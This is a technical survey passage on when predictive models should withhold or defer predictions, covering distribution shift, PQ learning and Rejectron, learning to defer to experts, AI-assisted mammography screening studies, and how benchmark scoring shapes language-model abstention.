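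Disagreement among models did better, although it doesn't measure the passage of time either. Doku suggests that models tend to disagree about predictions that are difficult for any reason. The differences are small and come from a single dataset, split at one point in time. The results show convincingly that counts stopped being useful, but are weaker evidence that counts do harm.

Training a classifier to detect errors did not reliably solve the problem. Doku trained one to find ratings with unusually large errors, and the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.711 on the training ratings to 0.624 on later ones. Some of that drop may be overfitting, since Doku reports no result for new ratings from the original period.

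### When someone chooses the inputs

Shift can also be deliberate. An uncertainty score depends on the input, as the prediction does, so an attacker who can try out inputs can search for one that the model gets wrong and the score marks as safe. If a detector is added, the attacker can try to fool that too. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the proposed adversarial-input detectors they examined.

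An attacker can also try to raise a model's uncertainty, for example to fill a hospital's review queue and leave doctors less time for real cases. The system's operator may want to raise it too. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve.

An attacker can defeat an ordinary selective classifier with a single confident error. The region where the classifier makes predictions is fixed before testing, so an attacker who finds one misclassified input in that region can submit it repeatedly. If every test input is a copy of it, the error rate is 100%, however rare such inputs were in the calibration data.

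### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a guarantee is still possible if the learner can look at the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which predictions to withhold. They call this PQ learning. The training inputs come from a distribution *P* and the test inputs from any other distribution *Q*. The learner has to keep two rates low:

$$\text{rej}_P=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim P}(\text{withheld}),\qquad \text{err}_Q=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim Q}(\text{kept and wrong}).$$

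A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the sum of the two is at most *ε*. The definition limits withholding only on inputs like the training data, since a learner may have to withhold everything if *Q* doesn't overlap with *P*. The share withheld under *Q* is at most rej_*P* plus the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

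Like the generalized risk in the first section, err_*Q* is a share of all test inputs, so the error rate among the kept predictions can be much higher.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary model. It then searches for another rule that agrees with the model on every training input but disagrees on many test inputs, and withholds predictions wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until no such rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the test inputs.

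Suppose patients die exactly when a blood value exceeds an unknown cutoff. In the training data, survivors have values up to 4, and patients who died have values of 6 or more. The model puts the cutoff at 5. A new hospital has 1,000 patients, and 300 of them have values between 5 and 5.8. None of the others have values between 4 and 6. The model predicts death for those 300, but a cutoff of 5.8 fits the training data equally well and predicts survival, so Rejectron withholds their predictions.

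The error guarantee holds because the true rule is one of the candidates and agrees with the model on every training input. If the model were wrong about many of the kept test inputs, the search could continue by selecting the true rule. When the search stops, the share of test inputs that are kept and that the model gets wrong is therefore below the limit.

Rejectron also withholds few inputs from *P*. Every rule the search uses agrees with the model on all the training inputs, so Rejectron never withholds any of those. Each round removes more than a fraction *ε* of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/*ε* rounds and the withheld region can't become very complicated. If a fairly simple region contains none of a large number of training inputs, it is unlikely to contain many new inputs from *P*.

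Turning this argument into numbers requires a measure of how flexible the candidate rules are. The VC dimension *d* is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, which is 10 for linear rules with nine features. With *n* labelled training inputs and *n* unlabelled test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that rej_*P* is at most *ε*\* and err_*Q* at most 2*ε*\*, where

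$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For *d* = 10, *δ* = 0.05 and 100,000 inputs of each kind, the limits are 9.9% for withholding and 19.9% for errors. With 10 million of each, they fall to 1.2% and 2.3%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes of rules no learner can improve on the √(*d*/*n*) rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning without shift is much faster, at about *d*/*n*.

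The guarantee assumes that the true rule is the same in training and in use, that it belongs to a known class, and that the labels contain no noise. These assumptions replace the assumption that the future resembles the past. If the best rule in the class is wrong for a share *η* of cases, no learner can guarantee that errors and withheld predictions stay below a constant times √*η*. With 1% noise, this limit is on the order of 10%.

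The blood test example shows why the known class matters. Every cutoff between 4 and 6 predicts death for a patient with a value of 20, so Rejectron keeps that prediction. If the value is high only because the new hospital uses different units, the true rule is no longer a cutoff on the recorded value, and the prediction may be a confident error.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a version of the method on handwritten letters. It was highly accurate and mostly withheld the inputs it was meant to. These were repeated errors in one test and, in another, capital letters, which were absent from training. However, Ginsberg and colleagues list several obstacles to using Rejectron in practice. It handles only two classes, its searches need training sets that grow with the square of the number of examples, and it has no protection against overfitting.

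### Inputs injected into a sequence

Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs, but many systems have to decide about each input as it arrives. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a sequence of *T* inputs. Clean inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and an adversary inserts any number of others. The learner doesn't know which inputs are clean, but every input has its true label, given by a fixed rule from a class with VC dimension *d*. The learner is penalized for mistakes on any input, but for abstentions only on clean ones.

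If the learner knows the clean distribution, it can do remarkably well. For any *β* above zero,

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected clean abstentions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

With *β* = *T*, *d* = 10 and a million inputs, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on an average of at most two clean inputs, no matter how many inputs the adversary inserts.

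The learner tracks the rules that fit all the labels so far and keeps a score of how much freedom they leave. For each new input, it calculates what the score would become under each possible label. If both results are large, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger result. If that prediction is wrong, the score drops to the smaller result, a cut of at least a quarter. The score starts no higher than (1 + *β*)^*d* and never falls below 1, which limits how many mistakes the learner can make.

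Not knowing the clean distribution makes the problem much harder. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension *d*. Over *T* inputs, mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs both grow roughly as *T*^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues improved this to about *T*^*α* mistakes and *dT*^(1−*α*) abstentions on clean inputs, for any 0 ≤ *α* < 1, and proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Leaving out constants, the bounds for a million inputs with *d* = 10 and *α* = ½ are 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions on clean inputs.

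These results assume that the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. If the adversary reacts to the learner, the guarantee for linear rules with *p* features has an additional term of *p*⁵ log⁵ *T* mistakes. With two features and a million inputs, this term is about 16 million, so the guarantee is useless at that length unless the omitted constant is very small.

The model also assigns no loss to abstaining on an inserted input. This is reasonable when the only aim is to serve genuine users well, but a hospital would still have to review the inserted cases, and the guarantees don't limit their number.

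### Imitating an expert in a changed environment

A robot or self-driving car makes a sequence of decisions in which each action affects the next situation. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only the situations the expert encountered in the new one. For example, a company might have steering data from its cars in one city but only dashcam footage from another. The learned policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it should perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

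The SeqRejectron method chooses one policy that fits the demonstrations and a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit them. It follows the chosen policy until any validator would act differently, then stops.

A few validators are enough. If we draw 20 validators and one more policy at random from the same distribution, all 21 are interchangeable, so the chance that the extra policy departs from the chosen one before every validator does is at most 1 in 21. A result from game theory extends this to a way of choosing validators that works about as well against any policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's.

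Applying Rejectron separately at every step would need a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth when the total cost of a run is bounded and the policies are deterministic. But it needs recordings of the same expert in the new environment, and the guarantee counts only costs incurred before the policy stops. Stopping in the middle of a motorway may be worse than continuing. (Asking a mentor for help is an alternative to stopping, which a later section covers.)

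### Which checks detect a shift

A batch of inputs can reveal a distribution shift that no single input would. One emergency department X-ray without a chest tube is unremarkable, but a thousand in a row would be very unlikely if the patients were like those in the training data.

Tests for shifts in the input data often compare the model's output probabilities on new and old inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues report that such a test detected several artificial image shifts with about 200 inputs. These tests can't detect every shift, because different sets of inputs can produce the same distribution of outputs. If a model remains confident on corrupted images, for example, the test may show little difference.

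Ginsberg and colleagues developed a more sensitive test from the idea behind Rejectron. They train new classifiers to agree with the model on its training data but disagree with it on the new inputs. Each new input has a small weight, 1/11 if there are ten, so that disagreeing on all ten counts for less than agreeing on one more training example. They repeat this with fresh inputs from the original source. If disagreement is easier to achieve on the new inputs, the training data don't determine how to classify them, and the shift may be harmful. The test outperformed existing methods with as few as ten inputs. But it misses mistakes shared by every classifier that fits the training data, as with the creatinine models, because none of those classifiers disagrees with the model.

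Another option is to measure how far the model's internal features have moved from those of its training data. Lehmann and colleagues consider this more promising than confidence, but they didn't test whether it improves withholding. It may work least well for encoders whose features hardly move when inputs are corrupted, and these encoders tended to be more overconfident.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
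|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | One input | Any input on which the model is wrong but sure |
| Comparison of output probabilities | A few hundred inputs | Shifts that leave the outputs looking the same |
| Disagreement test | As few as ten inputs, and new training | Mistakes shared by all the classifiers that fit |
| Error rate on recent kept predictions | Known outcomes | Errors in rare groups |

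Only the last check can detect a change in outcomes among patients whose records look the same as before, such as a new strain of a disease that is deadlier but causes the same symptoms. A hospital with an error rate of 1% on kept predictions could check 100 of them at random each month and investigate if at least five were wrong. It would have a false alarm in about 0.3% of months. If the error rate rose to 10%, the check would have a 98% chance of catching the change in the first month, but only a 56% chance if the rate rose to 5%. The hospital also has to wait for the outcomes, and it continues to rely on the predictions in the meantime.

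## Deferring uncertain predictions to a person

Chow's rule compares the model's conditional risk with the loss from withholding, which can vary between inputs. When a system defers to a person, that loss is the person's own conditional risk on the same input, *r*ₚ(*x*), plus the cost of asking, *c*. If *r*ₘ(*x*) is the model's conditional risk, deferring therefore lowers expected loss exactly when

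$$r_m(x)>r_p(x)+c.$$

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially the same rule for any loss function and any fixed model. The rule treats each case separately, so it doesn't cover a learner who can ask a mentor for help during a sequence of decisions. A later section discusses that setting.

Suppose a hospital's model makes predictions for 1,000 patients. It is wrong for 1% of the 800 easy cases and 20% of the 200 uncertain ones. The hospital can use the model alone or give the uncertain cases to a doctor:

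| | Errors on 800 easy cases | Errors on 200 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Doctor takes the 200 and errs on 10% | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Doctor takes the 200 and errs on 25% | 8 | 50 | 58 |

If each question to the doctor counts as 0.05 errors, the 200 questions add the equivalent of 10 errors to the total, and deferral is worthwhile only if the doctor errs on fewer than 15% of the uncertain cases.

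The doctor's average error rate can be misleading. Suppose the doctor is always right about the easy cases and wrong about 25% of the uncertain ones. Deferring the uncertain cases would then raise the total from 48 errors to 58, even though the doctor's average error rate is only 5% (50 errors in 1,000 cases), compared with the model's 20% on the uncertain cases. If the doctor's time cost nothing, the best division would give the doctor the 800 easy cases and the model the 200 uncertain ones, for a total of 40 errors.

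### Learning when to defer

An uncertainty score estimates only how likely the model is to be wrong. Learning to defer uses past cases to estimate this for both the model and the person. The system trains on the input, the true outcome and the person's prediction, and learns which cases to pass to the person. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed the method in *Predict Responsibly* (2018).

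The natural quantity to minimize is the deferral loss, which adds up the model's errors on the cases it keeps, the person's errors on the rest and a penalty for asking. This loss is very hard to minimize directly because neural networks learn by making small changes to their weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and a small change usually leaves every decision, and therefore the deferral loss, unchanged.

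Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for the deferral loss. According to Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Madras and colleagues combined the model's log loss on the cases it keeps with the person's log loss on the rest. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag took a different approach in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treating "defer" as an additional class. If *q* is the network's probability for each option and *y* the true class, their loss without a cost of asking is

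$$-\ln q_y-\mathbf{1}\{\text{the person is right}\}\,\ln q_{\text{defer}}.$$

Let *p*ₖ be the true probability of class *k* for a given input and *a* the chance that the person is right about it. The average loss on that input is lowest when

$$q_k=\frac{p_k}{1+a},\qquad q_{\text{defer}}=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

"Defer" therefore gets the highest probability exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the best possible prediction. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of survival and the doctor is right about such patients 80% of the time. The network's ideal probabilities are 0.39 for survival, 0.17 for death and 0.44 for deferral, so it defers. If the doctor were right only 60% of the time, survival would have the highest probability, at 0.44 compared with 0.38 for deferral.

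This property, called Bayes-consistency, means that as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum over all possible functions, the deferral loss approaches its minimum too. But a real network can't represent all possible functions, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe two guarantees that account for this. Realizable consistency means that if some network of the chosen kind has zero deferral loss, minimizing the surrogate loss will find one that does. A consistency bound limits how far the deferral loss can be above its minimum, given how far the surrogate loss is above its own, with corrections for what the networks can't represent.

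A surrogate can have one guarantee without the other. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues showed that the 2020 loss lacks realizable consistency and proposed one that has it. It was not known whether their new loss was also Bayes-consistent until 2024, when Mao and colleagues found a family of losses with all three properties. Their 2025 paper extends these results to systems that choose among several experts. One of its new losses has all three properties when the network learns to predict and defer at the same time.

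None of these guarantees limits a hospital's error rate. Bayes-consistency and realizable consistency describe what happens when the surrogate loss reaches its minimum, which finite data can't ensure. Realizable consistency also applies only if perfect decisions about when to defer would eliminate every error. In the 1,000-patient example, this would require the doctor to be right whenever the model is wrong, and the system to recognize all those cases in advance. The hospital still needs to test the finished system on new cases, including those the system defers.

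A hospital that bought its model may be able to train only the deferral decision, and Soen and colleagues propose a method for doing so. They reweight the patients twice, once to favour those on whom the model has a low risk and once to favour those on whom the expert does. In the simplest version, the weights are proportional to e^(−*r*ₘ/*γ*) and e^(−*r*ₚ/*γ*), where *γ* controls how strongly risk affects them. The ratio of the first weight to the second depends only on the difference between the two risks, so deferring when the ratio is low gives the rule at the start of this section.

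The version that Soen and colleagues find more convenient averages e^(−loss/*γ*) over the possible outcomes, which changes the order in which cases qualify for deferral. Under 0-1 loss with a small *γ*, the ratio is close to the model's accuracy divided by the expert's. It is 0.89 if the model errs 20% of the time and the expert 10%, and 0.80 if the model errs 60% of the time and the expert 50%. The second case qualifies first, although deferring either one would prevent the same number of errors on average. In experiments, the method was competitive with common alternatives and more robust to corrupted data.

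Collecting the training data may be harder than choosing a loss. Doctors would have to record their own judgments on many past cases, and with several doctors, the standard methods need an answer from each of them on every case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) query at most one expert per training case, and only when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree enough about that expert. Their method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries, but it doesn't limit how many cases the finished system sends to experts.

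### When reviewers are short of time

If doctors can't review every case that would benefit, the system should send them the cases where their review would reduce the expected loss most. Pugnana and colleagues prove this for a system that can defer at most a fraction *β* of inputs. It should defer an input when the expected reduction in loss is above a threshold, set so that it defers no more than this fraction. The threshold can't be negative, so the system should leave some of the doctors' time unused if they would do no better than the model on the remaining cases.

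Uncertainty can put the cases in the wrong order. Suppose the 200 uncertain patients belong to two groups of 100, and the doctors have time for only one group:

| | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Errors that review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25% | 19% | 6 |
| Group B | 15% | 1% | 14 |

The model's predictions are less certain for group A, so a system that ranks patients by uncertainty sends that group to the doctors. This reduces the total number of errors from 48 to 42, but sending group B instead would reduce it to 34. This could happen if group A's symptoms are ambiguous to everybody, while doctors can recognize group B's condition from something that isn't in the model's input.

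Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, estimated how much time deferral could save conservationists. Cameras in the Serengeti take photographs whenever something moves, and most of the pictures contain no animal. The researchers chose a system that deferred about 1% of images, or roughly 1,000 of the 109,000 taken in a month. They estimated that people would need at most 3 hours to check these, compared with 302 hours to check all of them. But the 302 hours is based on ten seconds per image, and they estimated that an easy image takes only one second. If easy images are counted at one second each, checking everything would take about 33 hours. The saving is still large, but hard cases take longer to check, so their share of reviewers' time is always larger than their share of the images.

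### When choosing one decider wastes information

The deferral rule gives each case to either the model or the person, even when each has information that the other lacks. Pugnana and colleagues show how much accuracy this can lose. Suppose four diagnoses are equally common. The patient's vital signs, which only the model uses, narrow them to two. The patient's account, which only the doctor hears, narrows them to a different pair, and only one diagnosis fits both. The model and the doctor are each right half the time, and no rule that chooses between them based on the vital signs can do better. Even if someone always knew in advance which of them was right, accuracy would reach only 75% when both guess at random between their two options. A system that used both the vital signs and the patient's account would always be right.

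Pugnana and colleagues propose an alternative to deferral called "learning to ask". When the system requests a person's input, a second model combines the person's answer with the original input to make the final prediction. They tested it on about 4,400 chest X-rays. At least three physicians had checked each X-ray for four conditions. Learning to ask did no better than deferral when the simulated expert reported only whether the patient was healthy, but it was up to about 5 percentage points more accurate when the second model received the share of physicians who had reported each condition.

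That comparison favours learning to ask, because the simulated expert in the deferral system gave a single answer drawn at random from the physicians' opinions, while the second model received a summary of all of them. Some of the gain may therefore come from consulting several physicians instead of one. Still, the failure with a yes-or-no answer suggests that a hospital has to collect more than a verdict from its doctors to benefit from combining their knowledge with the model's.

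### Evidence from breast screening

Mammography is a good test of deferral because two radiologists normally read each exam in European screening programmes, and radiologists are in short supply. Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested an uncertainty-based system in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025). *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the main results. The study used 41,469 exams from 15,522 women, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. These included 332 cancers found by screening and 34 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Verboom and colleagues used exams from half the women to set the system's thresholds and exams from the other half to test them.

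HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025) describes an AI model that gave a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score for each exam. If the model was certain, its prediction decided whether the woman would be recalled for further tests. Otherwise, the system used the two radiologists' original decision. The best of the eight uncertainty scores was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region of the breast.

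The model decided 38% of the exams by itself, and the rates of recall and cancer detection hardly changed. The AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 on the exams where the model was certain and 0.87 on the others. The certain exams contained 9.8 cancers per 1,000, compared with 8.6 among the uncertain ones, so a lower cancer rate doesn't explain the higher AUROC.

Even on the certain exams, the model found slightly fewer of the cancers than two radiologists did (85.4% against 88.9%). Because the radiologists were at least as good at finding cancer, the case under the deferral rule for using the model on these exams depends on the cost of the radiologists' time. The test half contained only about 183 cancers, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss in detection. One cancer the system would have missed was an early, non-invasive tumour in a 52-year-old woman. The model had classified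 her exam as normal with high confidence. One of the two radiologists had also judged it normal, and she was recalled only after arbitration.

Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams where the model was uncertain. This overlap reduces the benefit of deferral, as with the doctor who errs on 25% of the uncertain cases. But according to AJMC's *AI assisted mammogram readings reduce radiologist workload maintain performance*, the method worked even with a model that was less accurate overall than a single radiologist. The deferral rule would lead us to expect this, because the model needs to be good only on the exams it doesn't defer.

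The study was retrospective, so no radiologist knew that a model had deferred an exam, and nobody measured reading time. The remaining 62% of exams may take longer than average to read. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures probably won't carry over exactly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

Larger and prospective studies have mostly sorted exams by estimated cancer risk rather than by uncertainty. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which an AI system cleared low-risk exams without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every exam. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* explains that the trial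 randomly assigned over 100,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which one radiologist read the low-risk exams, two read the high-risk ones, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

| | Verboom and colleagues | Spanish study | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Retrospective | Prospective | Randomized |
| How the AI sorted exams | Uncertainty | Risk | Risk |
| Reduction in radiologists' workload | 38% | 63.6% | 44% |
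| Cancers found, compared with double reading | 6.6 against 6.7 per 1,000 | 7.3 against 6.3 per 1,000 | 29% more |
| Recalls, compared with double reading | 23.6 against 23.9 per 1,000 | 55 against 48 per 1,000 | No increase in false positives |

The MASAI figures for workload and cancers found are from Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*. The trial also reported a 12% lower rate of interval cancers, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The lower rate matters because the extra cancers found at screening could include tumours that would never have caused harm, whereas interval cancers surface later despite screening.

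The Spanish study's results were less favourable. Seven more women were recalled for each additional cancer found, and the recall rate failed the study's test of noninferiority, which checks that a new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The increase came from ordinary digital mammography. Detection and recall remained stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

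Sorting exams by risk or by uncertainty has similar effects for healthy women, because a very low probability of cancer is also a confident prediction. When the probability is high, sorting by risk sends every exam to radiologists, but Verboom's system recalls the woman without a radiologist if the model is certain. The AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions alone, and RSNA notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The trials are good evidence that AI can safely reduce the amount of reading, but they don't test whether an uncertainty score picks the right exams to defer.

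The German PRAIM study, reported by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, was larger still, but it didn't test automatic deferral. It followed 463,094 women at 12 sites, and 260,739 of them had exams read with AI support. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the exams they read with it may have differed from the others. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support. EMJ's *AI-Enhanced Mammography Screening Shows Promising Results in Nationwide Study* mentions a 56.7% reduction in workload, which is an estimate from a later analysis of the data. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that a new British trial will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second reader.

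### How people respond when a model defers

A retrospective study assumes that people decide deferred cases just as they would have without a model. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether there was an animal in 80 photographs that the model had deferred, chosen so that the model's own prediction was right for half of them. For some photographs, the participants learned that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. Their average accuracy was:

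| | Not told of the deferral | Told of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | About 56% | About 59% |

The second row follows from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Telling participants that the model had deferred raised their accuracy, perhaps because they concentrated harder on a photograph they expected to be difficult. Showing them the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. When they saw a prediction without any message about deferral, a correct one raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Participants already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction could change fewer of their answers.

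The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from showing predictions. In the full set of deferred photographs, the model was right 57.7% of the time, not 50%. With that proportion, the same two effects would lower accuracy by less than 1 point on average.

The experiment also shows that deferral can prevent few errors when the cases a model gets wrong are also hard for people. When participants couldn't see the model's prediction, they correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. At those rates, they would correctly classify about 60% of the full set of 1,297 deferred photographs, 2 percentage points more than the model. Deferral would prevent roughly 25 errors in a collection of about 150,000 photographs. The volunteers who originally labelled the collection were correct on 96% of all its photographs, and assuming the same accuracy on the deferred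 ones would have suggested a much larger benefit.

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, by contrast, a message about deferral increased the share of needed treatments that doctors failed to give. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and the system showed its predictions for some conditions and withheld them for others. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that doctors may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions with visible predictions. Neither could happen in the Serengeti experiment, because each photograph involved only one decision.

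Withholding the predictions was still better than showing them. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct, and doctors who saw them made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 55% when the system deferred. The gain came from fewer unnecessary treatments. When treatment wasn't needed, doctors who saw the predictions gave it in 55% of cases, compared with 41% when the system deferred, which was about the same as without AI. However, the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

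Experience with AI tools may limit the rise in missed treatments. The rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used an AI tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, so experience may not be the cause.

These effects can reverse the decision about whether to defer. Suppose a doctor working without AI errs on 15% of the 200 uncertain cases in the earlier example. Deferring those cases should reduce the total from 48 errors to 38. But Jabbour and colleagues observed accuracy 7 points lower with deferral than with no AI. If the message raises this doctor's error rate by the same amount, the total is 52, and the hospital would make fewer errors using the model alone. The deferral rule must therefore use the person's risk after reading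 the message.

Many evaluations don't measure how people respond to the system. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used emergency department records to study a system that hides predictions that are likely to be wrong. When the model was better than the clinicians, the combination outperformed the clinicians alone. But the researchers simulated the clinicians' responses, assuming that they always accepted a warning about certain high-risk patients, accepted 20% of the other warnings, and kept their original decision when the system hid its prediction. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues calls the last assumption into question.

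Another approach is to show every prediction but tell the reader how far to rely on it. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, reports a study of a system that marked each AI reading of a mammogram as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and advised radiologists to use their own judgment on the uncertain ones. Radiologists detected 95% of cancers with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI, with no significant difference in false alarms. These figures can't be carried over to ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. The test set must have contained a far higher proportion of cancers, because about a third of the exams that unaided readers called negative were from women with cancer.

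*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 272 participants information about an AI system's performance in five different ways. Telling participants the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how well it had done on similar past cases did, especially when it was confident and wrong. An uncertainty threshold would not have deferred those predictions, so information about similar cases may help people catch errors that deferral misses.

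## Abstention in language models

A language model can withhold an answer by replying "I don't know". Under Chow's rule, whether this is better than guessing depends on the chance of an error and the losses from errors and abstentions. A test can set those losses through the points it awards for each response.

### How a penalty sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, so answering is better than abstaining when

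$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

This is Chow's rule for 0-1 loss with a loss of 1/(1 + *L*) for withholding, or 0.25 when *L* is 3. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) for an abstention. When *L* is 3, "I don't know" scores 0.75, so a guess has a higher expected score only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

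### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models set *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing, because a guess might earn a point and an abstention can't. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, on average gets 4 more right and 36 wrong, and scores 64. If *L* were 3, the first model would still score 60 and the second −44.

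Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use scores on such benchmarks to choose between models and training methods, so they tend not to choose methods that reduce guessing. This account of the incentives seems right, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing they cause.

Kalai and colleagues separately explain why models make factual errors. The first stage of training teaches a model to imitate text, but some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern it could learn. In an idealized setting, they prove that the error rate after this stage is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

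The proof assumes that the model's probabilities for texts are calibrated. Calibration, which earlier sections treated as a protection, does not prevent wrong answers by itself. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays can be perfectly calibrated, but a date drawn from those probabilities will almost always be wrong. The model needs to abstain when no date has a high probability.

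Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the incentives on 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. They had each of four models answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model abstained. The error rates below follow from the scores they report with and without a penalty:

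| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check would have raised all four scores if each error had carried a penalty of just over half a point.

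Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they did this, a check using a second answer improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is not evidence for abstaining, because there they used the second answer to pick the better of the two. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

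### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 in its test of factual knowledge, whose net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The paper that introduced the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), treats accuracy and the "hallucination rate" as separate measures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the second as

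$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It can differ greatly from the share of answers that are wrong. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong. A model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines the other 81 has a rate of 10%, but 47% of its answers are wrong. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as right answers.

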